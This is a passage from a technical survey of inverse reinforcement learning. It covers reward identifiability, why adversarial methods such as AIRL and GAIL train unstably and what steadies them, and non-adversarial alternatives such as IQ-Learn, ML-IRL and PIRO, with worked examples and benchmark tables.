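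The true P is usually unknown, so they used random matrix theory, which describes the typical properties of large matrices with random entries. They proved that if each row of P is a random probability distribution, the rank condition holds with high probability when there are many states. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states were consistent with this.

This is weak reassurance because in a matrix of this kind, almost any state can lead to any other in one step, whereas a road leads to only a few other roads. The proof also averages the equations over the demonstrator's actions, which discards the comparison between actions that identified Δ above. The building with a corridor and two rooms that lead back to it satisfies the rank condition, yet its reward is ambiguous.

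The reinforcement learning method inside AIRL also seems to matter. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared two common methods, *soft actor-critic* (SAC), which reuses old experience and adds its own entropy bonus to the reward, and *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which learns from fresh rollouts. They tested five transfers, with five runs of each. Three were between mazes, and two were from a normal ant to one with disabled or lengthened legs.

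When AIRL learned the reward with PPO, a new policy trained on that reward with SAC performed nearly as well as one trained with SAC on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, whichever method trained the new policy. Yet on four ordinary imitation tasks, AIRL with SAC learned faster and scored higher than AIRL with PPO. These tasks differed from the transfer tasks, but the results suggest that good imitation is a poor predictor of whether the reward will transfer.

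The reason for the difference is unclear. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives that the reward recovered with SAC contains an extra entropy term that depends on the old dynamics. The derivation assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward alone while the learner also maximises entropy. If both maximise reward plus entropy with the same weight, as MCE IRL assumes, the term cancels. *On Reward Transferability* describes the same five transfers but attributes the difference to the higher variance of training on old experience.

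A third possible explanation is that SAC's extra entropy bonus pushes the policy towards more random behaviour than the demonstrator's, because AIRL's log-odds reward is zero for every action at the saddle point. The reported experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Evidence from a second environment

Cao and colleagues showed that a researcher can identify a reward up to a constant by observing the same demonstrator in two sufficiently different environments, even when the reward depends on the action. This holds as long as the reward is the same in both environments.

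The two doors show how this works. Let d be the reward for using the left door minus the reward for using the right door, and let m be the reward of the original left-hand room minus that of the other room. In the original building, the log-odds of going left are

d + m = ln 9

After the swap, the log-odds of going left are d − m. If the demonstrator now goes left 10% of the time, then d − m = −ln 9, so d = 0 and only the rooms matter. If the demonstrator still goes left 90% of the time, then m = 0 and only the doors matter. If the demonstrator goes left half the time, the doors and the rooms each contribute ln 3.

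Collecting more trips on the same map does not have this effect. Without discounting, shaping changes the value of every route between any two given points by the same amount, so Φ stays undetermined however many destinations the trips cover. At least some actions must lead somewhere different in the second environment, and the demonstrator's preferences must stay the same.

### Fixing one action's reward

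Economists need an identified reward for forecasts like Rawat and Rust's example of Danish car taxes, and they have a different remedy that works in a single environment. Magnac and Thesmar assume that the researcher already knows the reward of one action, called the *anchor action*, in every state. According to Kang, the anchor action in Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance is replacing the engine, and the cost of a new engine is assumed to be known.

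Write a₀ for the anchor action in state s. Its log-probability is Q(s, a₀) − V(s), and substituting the soft Bellman equation for Q(s, a₀) gives

V(s) = r(s, a₀) + γE[V(s′) | s, a₀] − log π*(a₀ | s)

The researcher knows r(s, a₀) by assumption and can estimate the transition probabilities and π* from data. Only V is unknown, and these linear equations have a single solution for it when γ is below 1. The values of the other actions are then Q(s, a) = V(s) + log π*(a | s), and their rewards are r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

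This method can handle action-dependent rewards and random outcomes, and it doesn't need linked states. But it requires the transition probabilities, which AIRL doesn't need, and a correct reward for every anchor.

A wrong anchor value leaves no trace in the fit. Suppose the anchor's true reward in state s exceeds the assumed one by k(s). Let e(s) be the expected discounted total of these errors for an agent that starts in s and always takes the anchor action. Subtracting the assumed equations from the true ones shows that the recovered reward is

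r(s, a) + γE[e(s′)] − e(s)

which is the true reward shaped with Φ = e. It predicts the observed behaviour perfectly. If k is the same in every state, the shaping only subtracts k from every reward. This is harmless in a task that never ends. At γ = 0.99, for example, an error of 0.1 everywhere makes the recovered values too low by 10, but the recovered rewards too low by only 0.1.

Errors that vary between states are more serious. In the original two-door building, suppose the corridor's anchor is the right door, with its correct reward of 0. Each room has only one action, so that action must be the anchor. If the researcher assumes its reward is 0 in both rooms, when it is actually ln 9 in the goal room, the equations assign a reward of ln 9 to the left door and 0 to the goal. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, and this reward does reproduce the demonstrator's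 90% rate of going left in the original building. But after the rooms are swapped, an agent trained on it still goes left 90% of the time.

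## Why adversarial training is unstable and what steadies it

AIRL's guarantees apply at the saddle point, where neither the policy nor the discriminator can improve, but the algorithm doesn't ensure that training reaches it. Training can cycle, stall or settle on behaviour that scores well with the discriminator but differs from the demonstrations. These failures have several causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

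### A reward that moves with the policy

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward stays fixed while the policy improves. AIRL's reward for an action is f(s, a) − log π(a | s), so every policy update changes the reward.

At the earlier junction, drivers turn left 60% of the time and the policy does so 20% of the time, which gives rewards of 1.10 for left and −0.69 for right. An optimiser that treated these rewards as fixed would make the policy turn left every time. The reward for a left turn would then fall to ln 0.6 ≈ −0.51, while the reward for a right turn would be enormous because the policy no longer makes one. The next full optimisation would therefore make the policy turn right every time.

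Limiting the size of each update helps only if the limit is tight enough. Suppose each round multiplies an action's probability by exp(η × reward) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With a step size η of 0.5, the share of left turns rises from 20% to 38%, then 49%, and settles at 60%. With η = 1 it reaches 60% in one round. With η = 2 it alternates between 90% and 20% forever, and with η = 3 the swings grow.

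This calculation assumes the discriminator is perfect after every policy update. If it is one round behind, the share of left turns cycles through 20%, 60%, 90%, 90%, 60% and 20%, even with η = 1. The right value of f stays fixed at this single junction, but on a longer trip it shifts with how often the policy reaches each junction, so the discriminator has to keep relearning it.

TRPO and PPO limit how much the policy changes in each update. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, limit changes to the reward instead. They point out that an ordinary gradient step on the reward can make the demonstrations less probable, and they derive a restricted step that guarantees improvement. However, the guarantee assumes that the policy is exactly optimal for the current reward, and finding such a policy is the planning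 problem that AIRL was meant to avoid. Their method also does not use adversarial training.

### A discriminator that is too strong

A large discriminator can memorise a small set of recorded trips. It then gives every rollout a D close to 0, however good the driving, so the policy gets no useful information about what to change.

GAIL's original reward, −ln(1 − D), is almost flat in this region, like the original GAN objective. AIRL's log-odds reward still differs between transitions. But if the discriminator has memorised the demonstrations, those differences may be noise, which AIRL's formula passes to the policy without shrinking it.

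The usual remedy is to regularise the discriminator, which means restricting how sharply it can separate its inputs. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared seven ways of doing this as part of a study that trained over 500,000 agents. A *gradient penalty* discourages steep changes in the discriminator's output as its input changes. *Spectral normalisation* rescales each layer so that it cannot magnify differences between inputs. *Dropout* switches off random inputs and units during training, and *weight decay* shrinks the network's weights.

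Spectral normalisation worked best overall, but dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, did about as well as the gradient penalty. On the four easiest tasks, regularisation made little or no difference. The best dropout setting removed half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units, so the discriminator could do its job with much less information than usual. Making the discriminator learn more slowly also helped. Without a regulariser, its best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

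The ranking of regularisers may not hold on other tasks. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) applied that study's settings to three simple arcade games. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, GAIL averaged 0.85 with no regulariser and 0.32 with spectral normalisation.

### A discriminator that is too weak

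Policy training searches for high rewards, so it tends to find transitions that the discriminator has scored too highly. If f is too high on a back street that no demonstrator used, the policy starts driving there. The discriminator can correct the error once it has rollouts from that street, but by then the policy may have found another error.

Orsini and colleagues started adversarial training from a policy already trained by behavioural cloning. The policy usually got worse at first because the early updates relied on randomly initialised networks, including the discriminator, and the pretraining brought very little overall gain.

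Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that one discriminator update per policy update is too few because it leaves a noisy reward that the policy can exploit. They train the discriminator alone for 250 steps, then update it three times for each policy update. In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, doubling the discriminator's updates slightly improved results on robot-hand tasks. These findings, together with the benefit of low learning rates, suggest that the right balance between discriminator and policy training depends on the task and the networks.

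The discriminator's accuracy is a poor guide to that balance. An accuracy of 50% can mean that the policy matches the demonstrator or that the discriminator is too weak to detect the differences. Fanconi and colleagues treat falling accuracy as progress only if performance on the task also rises, and in some of their runs performance didn't rise. They could check this because their tasks have correct answers, but a researcher inferring an unknown reward usually has no such test.

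### Quitting early and lingering

Many tasks can end early, for example when a walking robot falls over. Implementations often assign zero reward to all steps after the end, so the sign of the reward can affect behaviour regardless of what the discriminator has learned. If the reward is −0.5 per step, a 2-step episode totals −1 and a 10-step episode totals −5, so the policy learns to end episodes early. If the reward is +0.5 per step, the totals are +1 and +5, so the policy learns to prolong episodes, even if the task is to finish quickly.

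The sign depends on the formula that converts D into a reward. The table shows three common formulas.

| Reward formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.378 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL: −ln(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| AIRL: ln D − ln(1 − D) | −2.20 | −0.50 | 0 | 2.20 |
| ln D | −2.30 | −0.97 | −0.69 | −0.11 |

If the discriminator outputs 0.378 at every step, the policy therefore learns to end episodes early under AIRL's formula and to prolong them under GAIL's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) explains that AIRL's rewards tend to be negative early in training, when rollouts are easy to recognise, and that agents then often learn to end episodes early. AIRL's bias fades as D approaches 1/2, where GAIL's formula still gives a reward of 0.69 per step.

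GAIL's formula can give a policy more reward for driving in a loop than for copying the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator drives from A to B and then to the destination, while the policy returns from B to A once before finishing. With the best discriminator, D is 1/2 for the move from A to B, 2/3 for the move from B to the destination and 0 for the move back. At γ = 0.99, the total reward is 1.78 for the direct trip and 2.44 for the trip with the loop, because the policy gets the reward for driving from A to B twice. (Kostrikov and colleagues' version of this example uses base-10 logarithms, which changes the totals but not the conclusion.) AIRL's formula gives the move back a very large penalty, so the trip with the loop gets less reward than the direct trip.

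Kostrikov and colleagues also tested a discriminator that had learned nothing and always output 0.5. With GAIL's reward formula, a simulated one-legged hopper still reached about a third of the demonstrator's score, which was better than behavioural cloning. Episodes end when the hopper falls, so a constant positive reward was enough to teach it to stay up. A good imitation score on such a task can therefore come partly from the reward formula. The same formula failed completely when a simulated robot arm had to reach a block quickly, despite 600 human demonstrations.

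Their remedy is to learn a reward for the time after an episode ends. The agent then enters an *absorbing state*, which it never leaves and which the discriminator scores like any other state. Suppose demonstrators finish after 10 steps, the policy ends the episode after 2, and the comparison covers 20 steps. The demonstrators spend 10 steps in the absorbing state and the policy spends 18. If the discriminator's only input is whether the episode has ended, the log-odds are ln(10/18) ≈ −0.59 after the end and ln(10/2) ≈ 1.61 before it, which encourages the policy to continue. If the policy instead continues for all 20 steps, the log-odds before the end become ln(10/20) ≈ −0.69, which encourages it to finish.

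With absorbing states, the robot arm learned quickly from the same kind of human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues also found the technique crucial when episodes varied in length. GAIL's formula performed much better than the others on tasks where lasting longer was usually good, but that advantage disappeared once absorbing states were added.

Episode endings also affect the rewards that AIRL recovers. Under the conditions in the previous section, AIRL identifies the reward up to a constant, which is harmless if the task never ends or every episode has the same length. But if an episode can end early and the steps after it ends count as zero, adding 0.5 to the reward at every step can make a new policy prolong the episode. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the episode length, as Chirra and colleagues did with 1,000 steps on their simulated robot tasks.

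### Millions of new rollouts

GAIL can learn from very few demonstrations, but it needs many rollouts. Kostrikov and colleagues report that as few as 200 demonstrated transitions from four trajectories were enough on most of their benchmark tasks, but the policy could need 25 million environment steps. A real robot taking 20 steps per second would have to run continuously for over two weeks. TRPO learns only from the current policy's rollouts, so it discards them after each update.

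Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm, *discriminator-actor-critic* (DAC), stores all its transitions and reuses them. It recomputes each stored transition's reward with the latest discriminator, so the policy never learns from outdated rewards. DAC reduced the number of steps by a factor of about 10 on average. In Orsini and colleagues' comparison, all three methods that reuse old transitions also needed far fewer steps than PPO.

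The discriminator in DAC compares the demonstrator with a mixture of all past policies instead of the current policy. Importance sampling could correct for this, but Kostrikov and colleagues left it out because the weights are hard to estimate and can make updates erratic. They found the algorithm worked well without it.

The mismatch is more serious for AIRL because its formula subtracts the current policy's log-probability. Suppose the policy at the junction has reached the correct 60% of left turns, but the stored rollouts average 20%. The best discriminator still gives left turns D = 0.75, so their reward is still 1.10 and the policy keeps shifting towards left turns. For D to be 0.75, exp f for a left turn must be 1.8, three times the demonstrator's probability of turning left. The error therefore affects both the policy and the reward the researcher wants to extract.

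This may explain why subtracting log π significantly reduced performance in Orsini and colleagues' study. They attribute the result mainly to SAC, which adds an entropy bonus and reuses old experience. It would also fit the earlier finding that rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, although neither study isolates the cause. As a compromise, Fu and colleagues keep rollouts from the last 20 rounds, which limits how old the data can be.

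### Log-probabilities of continuous actions

At a road junction, log π(a | s) is never above zero, because a probability cannot exceed 1. A robot arm's actions are continuous, so π(a | s) is a probability density, which can be any positive number, and log π(a | s) can therefore be above zero.

Suppose a policy draws commands for seven joints from independent bell curves with standard deviation σ. As the policy becomes more consistent and σ falls from 1 to 0.01, log π for the most likely action rises from about −6.4 to about 25.8. For that action, f then has to rise by about 32 to keep the discriminator's output the same.

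A demonstrated action that the policy considers unlikely can cause an even larger change. If the action differs from the policy's average by 0.1 on every joint, then at σ = 0.01 its log π is about −324. The log-odds f − log π are so high that D is 1 to within rounding error. The discriminator weights each demonstrated transition by 1 − D, so this transition stops contributing to f even though the policy still gets the action wrong.

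Keeping σ above a minimum would prevent this. At σ = 0.1, the same action has a log π of about 6. Clipping the reward protects the policy from extreme values but not the discriminator, which uses log π before the reward is clipped.

The calculation shows what can go wrong, but there is little direct evidence that extreme values often cause training to fail. Orsini and colleagues found that clipping did not improve results with AIRL's reward formula, and their result on log π mainly concerns SAC.

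### Losing part of the demonstrated behaviour

A policy is rewarded only for what it does. If it stops using a side street that some demonstrators take, the discriminator may assign that street a high reward, but the policy won't receive it. Training can therefore produce a policy that reproduces only part of the demonstrated behaviour.

AIRL's formula gives only weak protection. With a perfect discriminator and episodes of equal length, maximising the log-odds is the same as minimising

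Σ π(x) log[π(x) / E(x)]

where π(x) and E(x) are the frequencies with which the policy and the demonstrator visit x. This is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the policy to the demonstrator. If 10% of demonstrators use the side street and the policy never does, the penalty is only ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11. If the policy instead spends 10% of its time on a street that demonstrators use 0.1% of the time, the penalty is about 0.37. If they never use it, the penalty is infinite.

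GAIL's formula corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which penalises the two errors equally. The penalty is about 0.04 for leaving out a street that 10% of demonstrators use, and the same for spending 10% of the time on a street that none of them use. It cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Ghasemipour et al. proposed FAIRL in 2020. It reverses the KL divergence so that the policy is penalised most for leaving out things the expert does. Its reward is −ℓ × exp(ℓ), where ℓ is the log-odds, which gives about −20 at D = 0.9 and −455 at D = 0.99. Orsini et al. and Chirra et al. both found that FAIRL performed poorly, and both suspect the exponential is the cause.

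The entropy bonus in AIRL's objective works against collapse by rewarding varied actions. But standard benchmarks are unlikely to show whether it succeeds, because they measure total reward, and a robot that has learned one good way of walking can score as highly as one that has learned every gait in the demonstrations.

### Half a million training runs

Orsini and colleagues tested which of more than 50 design choices affect performance on ten tasks. Five tasks involved simulated walking or running. In the other five, a simulated five-fingered hand had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks appeared twice, once with demonstrations from a trained policy and once with demonstrations from people. The algorithms received 11 demonstrations per task, but only every 20th step of each.

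The researchers set all the choices at random instead of varying one at a time. The first experiment varied 57 settings across more than 120,000 agents. After removing the clearly bad options, they varied 43 settings across more than 250,000 agents. For each option, they report the score that only the best 5% of runs exceeded, which is roughly what a user could expect after trying 13 random configurations. The score averages performance over all of training, so it favours methods that learn quickly.

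Some of the most important choices were details that papers may not mention. Rescaling the observations to a standard range often mattered more than the reward formula or the reinforcement learning method, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The discount factor also mattered, and values from 0.97 to 0.99 worked well everywhere. A discriminator with a single hidden layer gave the best results. AIRL's shaping term had little effect on performance, but Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that it is meant to make the reward transferable, not to speed up imitation.

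Several choices also interacted. For example, the best discriminator learning rate depended on the regulariser, so changing only the regulariser in a study can lead to the wrong conclusion. This makes it hard to interpret the many papers that compare a new method with an older one under a single configuration.

The results also depended on the source of the demonstrations. AIRL's log-odds formula performed best with demonstrations from trained policies when absorbing states were used, but GAIL's formula did better with human demonstrations. Human demonstrations also required more regularisation, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates, and they worked better when the discriminator ignored the actions. Orsini and colleagues conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones when testing these algorithms.

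They suspect that GAIL's formula did better because its penalty is bounded. People decided when the door or hammer task was finished, but every rollout lasted exactly 200 steps, so no policy could match the human demonstrations perfectly. An unbounded penalty may react too strongly to differences that the policy cannot remove. The lingering bias is an unlikely explanation because the policy could not control the length of its episodes.

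This evidence comes from only two tasks, and some of the human hammer demonstrations appear to have failed. In this comparison, "AIRL" means only the log-odds formula, so the result concerns imitation and does not show which method recovers people's rewards more accurately.

Adversarial training has the drawback of needing a lot of tuning. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of imitation algorithms under the same conditions and mainly recommended considering non-adversarial methods.

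### Searching for a better reward formula

GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL each derive their reward formula from a measure of the difference between two distributions. Chirra and colleagues instead searched for formulas that work well in practice. They gave a language model pairs of existing formulas, written as code, and asked it to combine them into new ones. They trained a policy with each candidate, measured how far its rollouts were from the demonstrations, and kept the best candidates for the next round. The search tested 200 formulas in three hours on a simplified version of Space Invaders.

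The best formula, in terms of the log-odds ℓ, was

reward = ½ × sigmoid(ℓ) × [tanh(ℓ) + 1]

where sigmoid(ℓ) is D itself. The reward rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. It is 0.25 when D is 1/2 and falls close to zero once ℓ is below about −1.8, a region that Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random behaviour. At ℓ = −2, a transition earns less than 1% of what it would earn at D = 1/2. Under GAIL's formula it earns 18%, so GAIL gives poor behaviour a noticeable reward.

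On the game used for the search, the new method, DAIL, scored 12.5% higher than GAIL, the best existing formula. Chirra and colleagues also tested it on two other arcade games and a group of simulated robot tasks, with ten demonstrations from a trained policy and 16 runs per setting. DAIL clearly outperformed the older formulas on the games. On the robot tasks it had the highest average, although AIRL had a slightly higher median. DAIL still beat GAIL when they replaced the reinforcement learning method, but it beat GAIL in only three of five regularisation settings.

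AIRL did poorly on the games, where episodes could end early. Chirra and colleagues attribute this to mostly negative rewards, which encouraged the agent to quit, as in the earlier example. DAIL's reward formula is never negative, so it encourages the agent to prolong episodes, which may help in games where the player needs to survive. That can't be DAIL's only advantage, because GAIL's formula is never negative either.

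DAIL has no theoretical guarantee, and its formula stays the same throughout training. Like GAIL, it is purely an imitation method, because every transition receives the same reward once the policy matches the demonstrator.

### Adversarial IRL for language-model reasoning

Fanconi and colleagues applied adversarial training to language models that solve problems step by step. The state is the question and the text so far, an action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the demonstrations are worked solutions. Models usually learn from such solutions through *supervised fine-tuning*, which is a form of behavioural cloning because it trains the model to predict each token of the demonstration.

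R-AIRL trains a discriminator to score tokens and uses its log-odds as the reward. It doesn't subtract log π, so AIRL's results about recovering a reward don't apply. A discriminator trained only to separate demonstrations from the model's own solutions could rely on writing style, which would again make it too strong. Unlike AIRL, R-AIRL therefore also labels the model's solutions as positive if their final answer matches the demonstration's. The negative examples are solutions with a different answer and demonstrations with deliberately inserted errors.

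The tests covered school mathematics (GSM8K, with human demonstrations), difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical exam questions (MedReason). The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in a single attempt. "SFT" is supervised fine-tuning, and the R-AIRL results are for the *sparse* version, which scores only the last token of a solution.

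| Model | GSM8K: SFT | GSM8K: R-AIRL | MMLU-Pro: SFT | MMLU-Pro: R-AIRL | MedReason: SFT | MedReason: R-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 48.1 | 48.5 | 65.4 | 67.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 47.2 | 43.3 | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 67.4 | 68.9 |

R-AIRL scored higher in seven of the nine comparisons. The gains on GSM8K are large, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in the other four wins. The comparison also leaves out the models' scores before either kind of training, so it is unclear whether R-AIRL improved the models more or fine-tuning on other people's solutions made them worse.

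Three techniques stabilise the training:

- *Replay buffers* store solutions from the 50 most recent batches, so the discriminator doesn't train only on the latest policy's output.
- Three discriminator updates for each policy update help the discriminator keep up with the policy.
- Clipping keeps each token's reward within a fixed range.

Clipping mattered little. In a test with a smaller model on GSM8K, accuracy was 58% without clipping and between 52% and 58% with various clipping limits. Fanconi and colleagues did not report separate tests of the other two techniques.

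Even with all three, a dense version that scored every token was less stable. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B reached 38.4% with dense rewards, compared with 85.8% with sparse ones. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator's errors on individual tokens, which make the reward noisier. Dense rewards still helped locate mistakes. When the researchers inserted an error into a correct solution, the largest drop in the dense reward was within seven tokens of the error in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model.

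The labelling rule may matter more than the adversarial training of the policy and discriminator. In a test on GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 31% without the answer-matching rule and 56% with it. The rule checks the final answer against the demonstration's answer, which is close to using an answer key. Ordinary reinforcement learning with an actual answer key scored 1 to 3 points higher than sparse R-AIRL on the same benchmark.

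## Maximum entropy methods without the adversarial game

The instability of adversarial training could come from the maximum entropy model itself or only from the way AIRL fits it. Written as a game between a reward and a policy, the fitting problem for MCE IRL is

max over r, min over π of E_demo[Σ γᵗ r] − E_π[Σ γᵗ r] − H(π)

where E_demo averages over the demonstrations, E_π averages over the policy's rollouts, and H(π) is the causal entropy. With the soft-optimal policy for π, this is the likelihood of MCE IRL. As shown earlier, it is concave for a linear reward, so gradient steps of moderate size reach its maximum.

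Instability in fitting therefore comes from the policy lagging behind a changing reward, not from the model alone. This lag is hard to avoid when exact planning takes too much computation. Four alternatives to AIRL deal with it in different ways.

### IQ-Learn: one function for reward and policy

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replaced the reward and the policy with a single soft Q-function. Any table of values Q(s, a) gives a policy through the softmax. Solving the soft Bellman equation for r also gives a reward:

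r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where V is the log-sum-exp of Q. Each Q corresponds to exactly one reward and each reward to exactly one Q, so searching over Q covers every possible reward. The policy is always soft-optimal for the current reward, which removes the lag.

The objective is now a function of Q alone:

J(Q) = E_demo[r(s, a) − r(s, a)²/(4α)] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

Here E_demo is a discounted average over demonstrated steps, and α controls a penalty on large rewards. Garg and colleagues also allow other penalties. They proved that J is concave in Q and has a single maximum.

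The penalty makes the recovered reward unique, but that reward can be wrong. In the earlier building with two doors, the demonstrator goes left 90% of the time to reach a goal room. The demonstrations show only that a trip to the left is worth ln 9 ≈ 2.20 more than a trip to the right. A very light penalty on squared rewards spreads this difference evenly over the two steps of each trip. The left door and the goal room get about 0.11 each, and the right door and the empty room get about −0.99 each. If the rooms swap places, both trips total −0.88, so a new policy trained on these rewards picks a door at random, although the demonstrator would go right 90% of the time. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics, which prevents simple reuse in a new environment.

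When outcomes are random, a researcher without a model of the dynamics can compute Q(s, a) − γV(s′) only for one observed next state, and the result can differ from the reward. In the earlier trip with traffic, joining the motorway has a value of −1.94, and the rest of the trip is worth −1 on a clear road and −2.87 in a jam. The formula therefore gives joining a reward of −0.94 when the road is clear and +0.94 when it is jammed. The actual reward for joining is the average of the two, which is zero.

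With continuous actions, such as a robot's joint commands, the sum inside V(s) becomes an integral that is usually too hard to compute. IQ-Learn therefore trains a separate policy with SAC to approximate exp(Q − V), alternating between updates to Q and updates to the policy. The policy can again lag behind Q, although it now has an explicit target.

On simulated robots with a single demonstration, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on the humanoid task, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 233 for GAIL. On the ant task, it scored 4,363, compared with 4,700 for the demonstrator and 2,299 for GAIL. The comparison did not include AIRL. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, later found IQ-Learn's training unstable. They could not match its scores for the ant and the humanoid, so they used the published scores instead.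 In Chen and colleagues' comparison, IQ-Learn scored only 1,848 on the humanoid.

### Maximum-likelihood IRL: alternating small steps

Zeng and colleagues kept an explicit reward. Their method, ML-IRL, maximises

L(θ) = E_demo[Σ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)]

where π_θ is the soft-optimal policy for the reward r_θ. This is the likelihood of MCE IRL, except that r_θ can be a neural network. Each round has four steps:

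1. Estimate the soft values Q of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Set the new policy's action probabilities proportional to exp Q.
3. Sample one demonstration and one rollout.
4. Change θ by α times the difference between the discounted sum of ∇r along the demonstration and the same sum along the rollout.

The policy trains on r_θ plus an entropy bonus, without a discriminator. But one policy update does not reach the soft optimum, so the gradient in step 4 is slightly wrong. Zeng and colleagues keep this error small by changing the reward more slowly than the policy.

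The toll example shows why this helps. Drivers pay on 30% of trips, and the correct weight on the toll is −0.85. Suppose each round moves the policy's log-odds of paying a tenth of the way towards their best value under the current weight. With α = 5, the weight starts at zero and drops to about −3.0 before rising again, and the policy's share of toll trips falls to about 20%. With α = 0.1, the weight approaches −0.85 without overshooting, but takes many more rounds.

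Zeng and colleagues proved that if α is proportional to 1/√K in a run of K rounds, the average squared gradient of L also shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. Halving it therefore takes about four times as many rounds. A point where the gradient is zero, called a *stationary point*, is the global maximum for a linear reward but may be only a local maximum for a neural network reward. The proof assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other under every policy, so it does not cover trips that end at a destination.

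ML-IRL did well with a single demonstration, scoring 4,984 on the ant task against 5,926 for the demonstrator. Zeng and colleagues left AIRL out of this comparison because it performed poorly even after considerable tuning. Their use of SAC for every method may explain this, since earlier experiments suggest that subtracting log π, as AIRL does, works badly with SAC.

The ML-IRL experiments did include AIRL in a transfer test, which repeated the 2017 disabled-ant experiment. A new policy trained on ML-IRL's state-only reward scored 187.7, compared with 320.2 for one trained on the true reward. AIRL scored 130.3 and IQ-Learn −1.0. The AIRL score is identical to the one Fu and colleagues published in 2017, so it probably comes from their paper, not a new run. If so, the gap between ML-IRL and AIRL may be partly due to different demonstrations and reinforcement learning methods.

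### Learning from logs with an estimated model

ML-IRL needs new rollouts in every round. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, removed that requirement by first estimating the dynamics from logged transitions. The policy then trains inside this learned model on

r_θ(s, a) + U(s, a) + entropy

where U is a penalty for actions whose outcomes the model predicts with little confidence. One way to measure confidence is to train several models and see how much they disagree. The rest of the method still alternates between one reward step and one policy step.

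The main result is that the learned model introduces an error into the likelihood of at most a constant times γ/(1 − γ) times the model's average prediction error on the states and actions that the demonstrator visits. The logs therefore need to cover only those states and actions. For a finite problem, the number of logged transitions sufficient to reach a given error grows with the number of visited state–action pairs times the number of visited states. Halving the allowed error quadruples the number of transitions.

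This is reassuring for fitting the demonstrations, but less so for predicting what drivers do after a bridge closes. The detour may use streets that no demonstrator took, and the bound doesn't cover the model's predictions or the reward on those streets.

The penalty can also distort the reward, because the demonstrations constrain only the sum r_θ + U. If a rarely driven street has U = −1, its fitted reward has to be 1 higher to predict the same behaviour. The bound doesn't reflect this error, since both likelihoods it compares include U.

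Zeng and colleagues report large gains over earlier offline methods on standard robot benchmarks. As in the online version, they guarantee an approximately optimal fit only for linear rewards.

### Limiting each change in the reward

Chen and colleagues showed that IQ-Learn and ML-IRL maximise the same likelihood, apart from IQ-Learn's penalty. Their own framework, *Trust Region Reward Optimization* (TRRO), maximises it too, using the restricted reward step mentioned earlier. That step relies on the bound

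L(new) ≥ L_old(new) − C × ε

where L_old(new) scores the new reward on the old policy's rollouts, ε is the largest change in the reward of any state and action, and C is a constant. TRRO chooses the new reward that maximises the right-hand side. If the reward stays the same, the right-hand side equals the current likelihood, so the best choice can never lower it.

This guarantee is weak because TRRO, followed exactly, avoids lowering the likelihood by never changing the reward. Discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ) for both the demonstrator and the policy, so changing rewards by at most ε can raise L_old by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, that is 200ε, while the theorem's C is about 1.9 billion with three actions and rewards between −1 and 1. Any change in the reward therefore lowers the right-hand side, so the best choice is to leave the reward as it is. The same is true for every discount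 factor between 0 and 1, because C always exceeds 2/(1 − γ).

Chen and colleagues note that C is often too large, which makes the updates too small. Their practical algorithm, *Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization* (PIRO), replaces C with a coefficient that it raises when an update changes the reward by much more than a target amount and lowers when the change is much smaller. PIRO also measures the change only on sampled states and actions, and replaces the exact policy with several rounds of SAC. With one policy round, one reward step and a coefficient of zero, it alternates between policy and reward updates in the same way as ML-IRL. PIRO itself has no guarantee, so the support for it comes from its experimental results.

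Chen and colleagues tested PIRO on five simulated walking or running tasks, three mazes that an ant has to cross, and a robot hand that has to turn a pen. Every method received ten demonstrations for the pen task and one for each of the others. The table gives the average true reward over five runs for PIRO and four of the twelve baselines.

| Task | Demonstrator | AIRL | GAIL | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | PIRO |
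|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5926.2 | 991.4 | 996.9 | 3589.8 | 5382.5 | 5967.2 |
| Humanoid | 5501.0 | 281.4 | 508.4 | 1847.5 | 5573.4 | 5954.9 |
| Walker | 5524.5 | 72.8 | 4158.1 | 3023.0 | 4794.7 | 5643.7 |
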